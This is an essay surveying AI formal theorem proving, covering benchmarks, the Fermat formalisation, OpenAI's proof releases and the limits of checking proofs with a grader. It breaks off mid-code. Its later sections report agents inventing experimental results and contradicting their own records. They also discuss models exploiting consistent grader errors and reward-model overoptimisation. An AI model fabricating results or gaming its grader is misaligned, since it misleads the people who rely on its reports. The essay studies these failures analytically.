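PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they tried and 21% of the FATE-X problems. They wrote in prose and had two and a half hours for five problems.

Most of the models worked out a prose proof before translating it into Lean. For four of the models, experts graded the prose from a single attempt at each problem. They found it correct far more often than the Lean code, even though the models had 64 attempts at each problem in Lean. The most common faults in the code were invented Mathlib lemmas and poor command of Lean, and the least common was failure to follow the prose argument.

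DeepSeek-R1, a general model, wrote more accurate prose proofs than the specialised prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and was better at noticing and correcting its own mistakes in prose. Yet R1 produced no valid Lean proof on FATE-H, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced three.

The models in this experiment wrote each proof in a single pass without feedback from Lean, so part of the gap came from the method. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave models a more realistic set-up. For each of 200 graduate and advanced undergraduate problems, the model received the prose statement and a Lean version written by an expert. It then had 40 turns to search Mathlib, run code and submit one final proof. The best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, still solved just 33.5% and averaged more than an hour per problem. The runner-up, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 18.5%. Weaker models often got stuck searching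 for lemmas that didn't exist.

By late October, this gap had almost disappeared. Vals AI's *ProofBench*, a public leaderboard based on the same project, lists three general Claude models that proved all 100 problems in its private test set. The March scores come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with these. On the new leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, proved 26 problems, and its successor Gemini 4 Argon proved 99 at the same average cost of 78 cents per problem.

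Both Gemini models had the same tools, checker and 40-turn limit, so the improvement must come from the models. Some of it may come from submitting proofs before the turns run out, rather than from better mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16% because it usually ran out of turns without submitting anything, although nearly every proof it did submit was correct.

Ravi and colleagues chose problems for ProofBench that could be stated and proved with what Mathlib already contained, so a perfect score doesn't mean that general models can now formalise any graduate mathematics. In FATE-X, by contrast, 38% of the problems need definitions that Mathlib lacked, an average of 2.4 each, and a prover has to establish the basic facts about each new definition before it can use it.

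### What detail costs in Lean

One ProofBench problem shows how much longer a formal proof can be than the idea behind it. The task is to find a bounded continuous function *f* on the positive numbers that tends to 0 as *x* grows, but so slowly that the integral of |*f*|ᵖ is infinite for every *p* > 0. The function *f*(*x*) = 1/log(*x* + 2) works because logarithms grow more slowly than any power of *x*. In particular,

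log(*x* + 2) ≤ 2*p* · (*x* + 2)^(1/(2*p*))

Raising both sides to the power *p* turns the right-hand side into (2*p*)ᵖ · √(*x* + 2), and √(*x* + 2) is at most *x* once *x* ≥ 2. This gives

*f*(*x*)ᵖ ≥ 1/((2*p*)ᵖ · *x*)

The integral of 1/*x* from 2 onwards is infinite, so the integral of *f*ᵖ is too. A mathematician might write this in three or four lines, but the Lean proof that Vals AI publishes takes 66, nearly 20 of them on the inequality alone. The prover has to show, for instance, that every quantity it divides by is positive.

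Axiom found the same pattern at the Putnam, where some calculus problems that people find easy were laborious for AxiomProver. Axiom says that proving a quantity positive could take long stretches of Lean. For problem A1, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* records 110 minutes, 7 million tokens and a 652-line proof. Justin Asher noted on Lean's forum that Harmonic's proof of problem 1 from the 2025 IMO runs to 96,000 characters, and wondered whether a skilled human could have written a much shorter one.

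Proofs also cost more when the library lacks material they need. To solve a ProofBench problem about the dimension of an intersection of algebraic sets, Aristotle first wrote about 450 lines of supporting theory. Logical Intelligence's AlephProver failed on the same problem several times with a budget of $75, then proved it for $113.

These costs have fallen quickly on material that Mathlib covers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 56 cents and under six minutes per problem on ProofBench, so the extra detail is a minor expense.

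### What prose costs in grading

A natural-language prover avoids these drawbacks, but a person has to check its proofs. In the FATE experiment, Lean could check 64 attempts per problem from each of eight models on 350 problems, or about 179,000 attempts in all. Experts graded natural-language attempts on only 200 problems, with one attempt per problem from each of four models, or 800 in all.

Grading effort also depends on how the proof is written. *A Brief Perspective from an IMO Coordinator* explains that a clean proof close to the expected one is quick to grade, while coordinators must work through a messy or unusual one to decide whether it is valid. They also need a consistent rule for how many points to deduct for a gap. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* collects readers' reactions to that year's proofs. Graders found DeepMind's clear and mostly easy to follow, but one reader who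 compared both companies' proofs of the same problem called OpenAI's impenetrable.

The larger risk is an error that nobody notices. Ravi and colleagues warn that a plausible proof may omit a critical case or cite a lemma that doesn't exist, and that even experts can miss such errors. At the 2025 IMO, for example, Aristotle drafted a mistaken argument, and formalising it exposed the error.

A contest with six problems, known solutions and experienced markers is about the easiest setting for grading prose proofs. A jury can also award points for a partial solution, while Lean accepts only a complete proof. The advantage shifts toward formal verification as proofs get longer or more numerous, and when no reference solution exists.

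### Do specialised provers still lead in Lean?

In 2025, training specifically on Lean gave at most a modest lead on FATE, and o3 matched the best specialised prover on FATE-H. The ProofBench results from October 2026 show no lead from Lean-specific training.

| System | Type | Problems proved (of 100) | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 100 | $0.56 | 6 minutes |
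| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 100 | $0.96 | 6 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 100 | $2.70 | 8 minutes |
| AlephProver | Specialised | 100 | $9.35 | 18 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 99 | $0.78 | 6 minutes |
| Aristotle | Specialised | 86 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The specialised systems had some advantages in this test. They could state separate helper lemmas, while the general models had to fit everything into the body of one proof. Aristotle also searched the web on 60 problems, which the other systems could not do. AlephProver scored 99 at first and reached 100 only after its developer asked for a second run with a limit of $500 per problem.

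Differences of a single point mean little, though. Vals AI used to reject proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. It now accepts them, and the change affected seven models by one problem each.

With several systems at or near 100%, ProofBench can no longer separate the best ones. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard is a harder test. It collects difficult theorems, most of which have a published proof in prose, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which human mathematicians settled only in 2025. Anyone can submit solutions, and Comparator checks them. In November 2026, the specialised system Axiom Prover led with 264 problems solved.

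This leaderboard doesn't control for time, money or number of attempts, so Axiom's position may be due as much to these as to specialised training. Its prover is also a set of cooperating agents rather than a single model. The ranking understates Aristotle's ability, because the organiser usually left out any problem that Aristotle could solve with a single query. Specialised systems may still be ahead on very long formalisations, but showing that would require a test that gives a general model the same budget.

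## Research mathematics: proving inside Lean or formalising afterwards

A benchmark problem comes with a formal statement and a known solution. In research, nobody knows in advance whether a conjecture is true, and Mathlib may lack the definitions needed to state it. On his blog in October 2025, Buzzard doubted that AI provers were ready for research, whether they wrote prose or Lean. Models that write prose make mistakes, and one mistake can ruin a proof. Lean's kernel rejects proofs that contain mistakes, but Lean lacked most of the definitions that modern research uses.

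A model can search for a proof inside Lean, as AlphaProof Nexus did with the Erdős problems. Lean gives immediate feedback on every step, and nobody has to read the finished proof to know that it is valid. But someone must first write the formal statement and any missing definitions, and the model has to supply details that a paper would skip.

A model can also write its proof in prose for people to check. It can then use any idea in the literature, whether or not Mathlib contains it, and readers can learn from the proof. But checking by experts is slow and expensive.

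The remaining option is to find the proof in prose and formalise it afterwards. Gaps in Lean then don't restrict the search, and Lean still checks the proof exactly if the translation succeeds.

### Prose proofs checked by people

A simple calculation shows why Buzzard worried about errors. If each of a proof's *n* steps is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, the whole proof is correct with probability *qⁿ*. For 1,000 steps, that is 37% when *q* = 99.9% and 90% when *q* = 99.99%. These figures are illustrative, and real errors are not independent. A model that writes proofs in prose therefore has to be extremely reliable, but a seemingly small improvement in reliability can make long proofs feasible.

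*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which works entirely in prose. It writes a proof, looks for errors and revises, with a language model as the verifier. The team ran it on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Experts graded 200 of its answers and found fundamental flaws in 137. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved the problem only under a reading that Erdős could not have intended, a failure that can also happen in Lean. Some of the remaining 13 solutions were already in the literature.

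Aletheia did better in February 2026 on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. According to *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), the system returned proofs for six problems and no solution for the other four, which left readers fewer proofs to check. Most of the experts consulted judged all six correct, though they disagreed about one.

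OpenAI ran an internal model on the same ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company acknowledges that one proof it had first thought correct was wrong.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had expected a square grid to be close to the best arrangement. The model found an arrangement with more such pairs by building a lattice in a higher-dimensional space and mapping it down to the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI privately asked a group of mathematicians, including Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin, to check the proof. Sawin soon improved on the model's construction. By August, according to OpenAI, five papers by other researchers had built on the result.

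These cases partly support Buzzard's first worry. Models writing in prose produced many wrong proofs, but also correct ones that experts could confirm. Some errors can also be repaired. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts how a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap in Andrew Wiles's proof in 1993, two months into the checking. Wiles spent a year repairing it, with help from Richard Taylor.

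### Ten results with Lean certificates

OpenAI added a formal check to its next set of results, published on 1 August 2026. These were proofs about ten problems in areas such as sphere packing, group theory and coding theory. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, worked with people to prepare the manuscripts, and then formalised each argument in Lean. By OpenAI's account, Lean played no part in finding the arguments.

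OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at its public prices, or about $200 per problem. Its wording refers to the total, although Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 for each problem. He noted that OpenAI did not say how much it had spent on problems the model failed to solve. The figure also excludes the cost of writing the papers and formalising the proofs.

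noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* puts the collection at 249 pages and notes that the Lean repository gives its status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had reviewed the files.

OpenAI's model was probably not the only one able to find such proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* relays Alpöge's statement that a public Claude model, with a generic prompt and no internet access, reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours. This is a second-hand report from a competitor's employee, and it lacks the details needed for a fair comparison.

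OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, a theorem about fluids with an external force acting on them, on 8 September. Hales notes that an AI-written formalisation accompanied the announcement. The formalisation supports the main theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues found that it does not support every lemma in the paper. A prose proof for fluids without such a force appeared on 20 November. Torres reports that Tao described it as readable but incomplete.

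### Fermat's Last Theorem and the missing definitions

The strongest evidence on Buzzard's second worry is Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had already been proved. The formalisation required large amounts of modern number theory that Mathlib did not contain, and Claude agents wrote the missing theory.

The proof starts by assuming that *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* = *cᵖ* has a solution for some prime *p* of at least 5. From this solution, mathematicians construct an elliptic curve known as the Frey curve:

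*y*² = *x*(*x* − *aᵖ*)(*x* + *bᵖ*)

A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that an algebraic object attached to this curve can't be broken into smaller pieces. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a highly symmetrical function called a modular form. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there must be another modular form, of a particularly simple type called level 2. No form of that type exists, so the original equation has no solution.

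The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was already in Mathlib, is one line and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Elliptic curves and modular forms appear only inside the proof, so a person who wants to know what Claude proved needs to check only that line. If an agent had defined "modular" wrongly, the proof might have failed, but Lean would not have accepted a false result, because it would still have required a valid derivation of the theorem from that definition.

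This helps only when the statement itself is simple, which the Hodge conjecture's is not.

The first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It represents the project as a graph whose nodes are theorem statements and whose links show the dependencies between them. An agent picks an unproved statement, and other agents can use that statement before its proof exists. Prove2Me also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and gives each statement a plain-language description so agents can find and reuse it.

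According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run lasted from 7 to 17 August. People wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Before working on a statement, agents usually asked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. A kernel can't do this because it can't distinguish a false statement from one that hasn't been proved yet.

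The agents also had to judge which route to take. On the fourth day, one agent had labelled a lemma as a few days' work, but another noticed that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. The second agent then found a shortcut that worked for the Frey curve. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening.

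The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. Claude built on Mathlib, followed a published exposition of the Wiles proof, and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects. According to Anthropic, the run used about six billion output tokens. At an illustrative price of $50 per million, these would cost $300,000, or about $10 per theorem, not counting input tokens. Compiling the result took a far more powerful machine than Buzzard's own.

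Smaller projects can be much cheaper. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Hales records how quickly autoformalisation has progressed. The table compares three AI projects with his own formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which people wrote by hand.

| Project | Lines of code | Time |
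|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 500,000 | 20 work-years |
| Large parts of a topology textbook, January 2026 | 130,000 | Two weeks |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, March 2026 | 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | Announced about a week after the 8-dimensional case |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | 13 million | 11 days |

Line counts exaggerate the progress because AI-written proofs are often bloated. The Fermat code is not yet in a form that could be merged into Mathlib, so other projects can't simply import it from the shared library. Even so, Buzzard told Anthropic that such work is now robust enough to build on. His worry about missing definitions was justified for Lean in 2025, but a gap in Mathlib no longer necessarily rules out a formal proof.

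### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model and puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from a single prompt, as Torres notes, so people gave little mathematical guidance.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them and fully solved about 6%.

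Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per problem on which some progress was made would be about 11 times as high, at $1,100 to $11,000.

One of the most important papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeros that matter for the Riemann hypothesis have real parts between 0 and 1 and are symmetric about the line at ½, so none of them has real part below 1/8 either. The result also limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). The paper is 199 pages long, but its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average can't be used to estimate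 how long it took.

Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, so a scoring program could not have settled most of them.

#### How many papers had Lean code?

Published counts differ because they measure different things. Buzzard writes on Xena that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, and he counts 290 theorems with code. Leech and colleagues say that 42% had a complete Lean certificate, but don't specify whether they mean papers or problems. If they mean papers, the total would be 303, close to Buzzard's count of theorems. Counts can also depend on when they were made, because OpenAI had said that it would add more formalisations.

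For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main result. That leaves about 252 main results that Lean has checked, or 35% of the release if each corresponds to one paper.

The reported number of results also varies. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 rather than 372. Additions to the repository might explain the difference, as might different definitions of a result.

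#### The withdrawn papers

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

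The withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code were more reliable. All three came from one mistake, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would more likely than not have landed in one of those. The better reason to trust the formalised theorems is that the kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

The withdrawals do show how errors spread when a model produces many connected papers at once. Another paper in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The question had been open since mathematicians settled the version for whole numbers in 1970. The proof relies on two other papers from the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. A human reader who checks only the main paper could miss a mistake in either of the others.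 A complete Lean proof can't have this problem, because it has to include everything it depends on, down to the axioms.

### Has Lean moved from discovery to certification?

Later in October, the gap between finding a proof and formalising it in Lean shrank to a day for the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which OpenAI's models proved on 18 October. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents both the original proof and the Lean version, which the company published on 26 October. When formalisation is this quick, a company can finish it before announcing a result, so readers don't have to rely on an unchecked paper.

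In OpenAI's August results, Lean was used after the proofs had been found, whereas AlphaProof needed Lean's response to every tactic. The general models could evidently keep a long argument correct without Lean, at least for the problems they solved.

Lean still has some role in discovery elsewhere. Anthropic says many of its recent results were formalised while Claude was still working on the proofs. Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. If a proposed lemma is false, the model can find out before building another 50 pages on it. Anthropic presents this as an impression and gives no comparison with the same model working only in prose.

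These results also can't show which approach solves more problems for the same money. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, about 2.5%, while OpenAI's model solved 9% of 4,000 problems. But OpenAI's model was newer, its problems were different, and the 9% includes partial solutions.

Autoformalisation has made exact checking practical for much more of research mathematics. It does not give Lean-based search an advantage, because a system that works in prose can have its finished proofs autoformalised too. The remaining difficulties are mainly statements with complicated definitions, which people still have to read, and proofs that nobody has yet managed to translate. More than half of the October papers had no Lean code. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalisations were still incomplete, so this may reflect the timing of the release more than any limit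 on what the model could formalise.

### What is known about training

A model that now works in prose may have learned to reason carefully by training with a proof checker. AlphaProof's developers published how they trained it with feedback from Lean, but much less is public about the general models. Anthropic describes the model that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem only as a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. In the First Proof announcement, an OpenAI researcher discussed training a model to reason more rigorously, which could be done with or without Lean.

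Developers can also reward correct mathematics by using problems with known numerical answers, which a simple program can check, or by having a learned grader judge prose proofs. eWeek cites the AI researcher Gary Marcus's point that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless synthetic practice. This could plausibly explain the rapid progress, but it doesn't show which kind of feedback these models received.

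The August results are therefore good evidence that a strong model can find research proofs without consulting Lean during the search. They do not show whether the model could have become that strong without an exact checker in training.

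## Tasks without a cheap, exact check

Right-or-wrong feedback is one possible explanation for AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei proposes a general "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

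Wei reasons that a model learns most when it can make many attempts and get an informative verdict on each. He lists five conditions for this: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. A sudoku is slow to solve but easy to check, while a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of test cases, can also make a task easier to check.

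His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so these benchmarks are a skewed sample of tasks.

Easy checking isn't enough for AI to succeed, either. Lean checks proofs in combinatorics as exactly as proofs in number theory, yet AlphaProof did far worse at combinatorics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a machine-learning training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The gain from a new technique is measurable, and the agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

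### What makes a check easy

"Easy to check" combines several properties that can vary separately: how much effort a check takes, how often it accepts bad work, how often it rejects good work, how much information it gives the model about a failure, and how much of the real task it covers. The table roughly rates five kinds of work on these properties.

| Work | Cost of a check | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected | Feedback | Coverage |
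|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Usually seconds or minutes of computing | Almost never | If any step is missing | The step that failed | The stated theorem, but not its interest |
| Program with unit tests | Usually seconds | Often, if tests are few | If a test is wrong or too strict | Which tests failed | The inputs tested |
| Design tested in simulation | Seconds to days | Where the simulator is too favourable | Where it is too harsh | A score | What the simulator includes |
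| Laboratory experiment | Days to years, plus materials | Through chance or poor measurement | For the same reasons | A few noisy measurements | The real effect, under laboratory conditions |
| Essay | A reader's time | Often | Often | Comments, which vary by reader | Potentially everything |

Proofs and essays are at opposite ends of most of these scales. Lean reliably checks whether a formal proof is valid, but it checks nothing else. A reader can judge whether an essay is true, original and worth reading, but another reader may disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

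Errors in a check do most damage in training when they are consistent. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's attempts is correct. The checker rejects a correct attempt with probability *r* and accepts a wrong one with probability *f*, and each accepted attempt earns a reward of 1. The average advantage (reward minus average reward) is then:

- Correct attempts: (1 − *p*)(1 − *r* − *f*)
- Wrong attempts: −*p*(1 − *r* − *f*)

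For an exact checker that also accepts every correct attempt, the last factor is 1. If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, it is 0.7, so training still moves the model in the right direction, but only 70% as strongly. Random errors therefore slow training without misdirecting it, although the useful signal can be hard to detect when correct attempts are rare.

But if the checker always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common. So a checker that wrongly accepted about 1% of bad attempts at the start can accept most of them by the end.

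### Training a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary prose, then used that grader to train a model that writes such proofs.

They began with 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these as 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was

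1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

Under this reward, a grader that gave a bad proof the right score earned full marks even if the faults it listed were imaginary. The team therefore trained another grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average quality of the grader's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

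The model that writes proofs also had to assess its own work. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The second part depends on whether the model predicted the right score and justified it correctly. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model rates it worthless and correctly explains why, and 0 if the model rates it perfect. The model therefore scores higher by finding and repairing faults before it submits, and by reporting those it can't repair.

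As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the grader needed new training data. The team ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check any faults the grader reported. If enough of the harshest analyses held up, the team gave the proof their score. If no run found a real fault, the proof got a 1. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. In quality checks, its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

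On hard problems, the finished system keeps revising its proofs until one passes 64 separate gradings or the system has completed 16 rounds. If each grading has an independent 10% chance of detecting a particular mistake, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, about 0.1%. But if the grader can't detect that kind of mistake at all, repeating the check doesn't help.

Human experts then marked the best proofs for 24 problems from three contests, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and judged 20 problems fully solved. The proofs for those 20 had passed all 64 gradings. On the other four, the model usually identified real faults in its own work. The grader evidently stayed useful after a model trained against it, but 24 problems are too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass.

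Research problems are harder to grade. Google DeepMind's Aletheia also used a language model as its verifier, but experts found fundamental flaws in most of the answers they graded.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a fixed grader fails under training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller graders to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model's answers to general instructions against one of these imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose, reached a peak and then fell. When the method was to generate many answers and keep the one the imitation preferred, the large model's score followed

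*d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the grader. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and beyond that more optimisation makes the answers worse. Optimisation did less harm with larger graders and with graders trained on more data. Shao and colleagues' repeated retraining is a way to move the peak further out before the writer reaches it.

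### Grading by written criteria

DeepSeekMath-V2's three-level scale is a simple rubric, a written list of criteria for a grader to apply. Rubrics can also split a vague question, such as whether a research paper is good, into narrower ones.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) used rubrics to test AI agents on open scientific problems. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and the conditions that any acceptable paper had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a separate integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

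The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an adequate paper, so they are more useful for rejecting papers than for accepting them. A paper that meets them all could still be dull or wrong.

The integrity failures also suggest that using such a rubric as a reward could encourage agents to invent results. Inventing results takes much less work than running an experiment, and a grader that reads only the finished paper can't tell the difference. The grader would also need the code and the records. Welleck used the criteria only to evaluate agents, so his results don't show how accurate the rubric would remain if developers used it for training.

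### Models judging one another

Another substitute is to have several models review each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's. A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier concludes that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas.

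Most of those studies were experiments on small language models, so a reviewer could check them by repeating them. Reviewers that rely on reading alone seem to do worse. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the AI paper reviewer it tested can't be trusted on its own. A review that also examined the agents' files exposed three kinds of failure. In tests by METR, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, where a reviewer has no code to run, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

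Good criticism may also fail to improve the work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had AI reviewers read their papers over dozens of rounds, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats and continued with the same unpromising approach.

These experiments tested models as reviewers, not as a source of reward. A panel of models, like a set of kernels, is harder to fool if its members make different mistakes. But models trained on similar data probably share many blind spots, and training a writer against the panel would reward it for finding them.

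### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Developers may not need a checker for every task if training on mathematics and code also improves a model's performance on other tasks. The evidence for this is mixed, even within mathematics. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained only to reach correct final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept other people's invalid proofs even when the flaws are obvious. This kind of training rewards a model for reaching the right answer even if its reasoning is faulty.

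In experiments with open-weight models across subjects, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards produced large gains on tasks like those in training. The gains carried over inconsistently to other areas and sometimes disappeared when tasks needed a different kind of reasoning.

Whether a model's gains generalise may depend as much on how training proceeds as on the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with little data, with noisy rewards, and with substitute rewards that the models generated themselves. In the models whose gains generalised, the training reward and performance on other tasks rose together for a long time before the reward levelled off. Developers can therefore treat an early plateau in the reward as a warning sign. The result is also some evidence that models can learn something general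 from an inexact reward.

The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* offers a more hopeful view of hard-to-check work. Its author asked 12 models released over three years to reproduce the same piece of research. Measuring partial progress revealed a steady trend behind what had looked like a sudden new ability. The earliest attempts were too poor to give a checker anything to grade, so the task would have seemed uncheckable at the time.

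That is a single task, and newer models differ from older ones in size, data and much else. The trend shows that models improved at work that is hard to check, but it doesn't show that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement.

### The "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote.

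The study gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language model calls, additional computing credit, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated the weak negative results as findings, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. The study used Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on the one question repeated with it.

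Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models, which for the first time include more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

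In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) uses benchmarks and data from inside AI companies to compare the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that difference may come from how each source defines and measures a task, but a gap this large suggests that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

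This is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests on successive models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do, and would need scores that reflect partial progress. A paper can improve a lot and still be rejected, so the number of acceptances could stay at zero for years while the models got steadily better.

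The gap's importance depends on how much of a job can be checked. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, on the blog AI as Normal Technology, appeals here to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share *w* of the work *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *w*) + *w*/*k*)

If half of the work becomes 100 times faster, the whole job is only about twice as fast. If 90% does, it is about nine times as fast. The blog's forecast is therefore for quick progress in areas with verifiable signals, such as making AI systems more efficient, but not for explosive progress overall.

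### Extending proof to the physical world

Some researchers want to extend formal proof beyond mathematics and software rather than accept inexact checks there. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a design with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

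A water tank that holds 100 litres can serve as a small example. An AI controller decides how much water to let in each minute, and the tank must never overflow. In Lean, the guarantee might look like this:

```lean
theorem tank_safe (level inflow used : ℝ)
    (world : 0 ≤ used)
    (controller : inflow ≤ 100 - level) :
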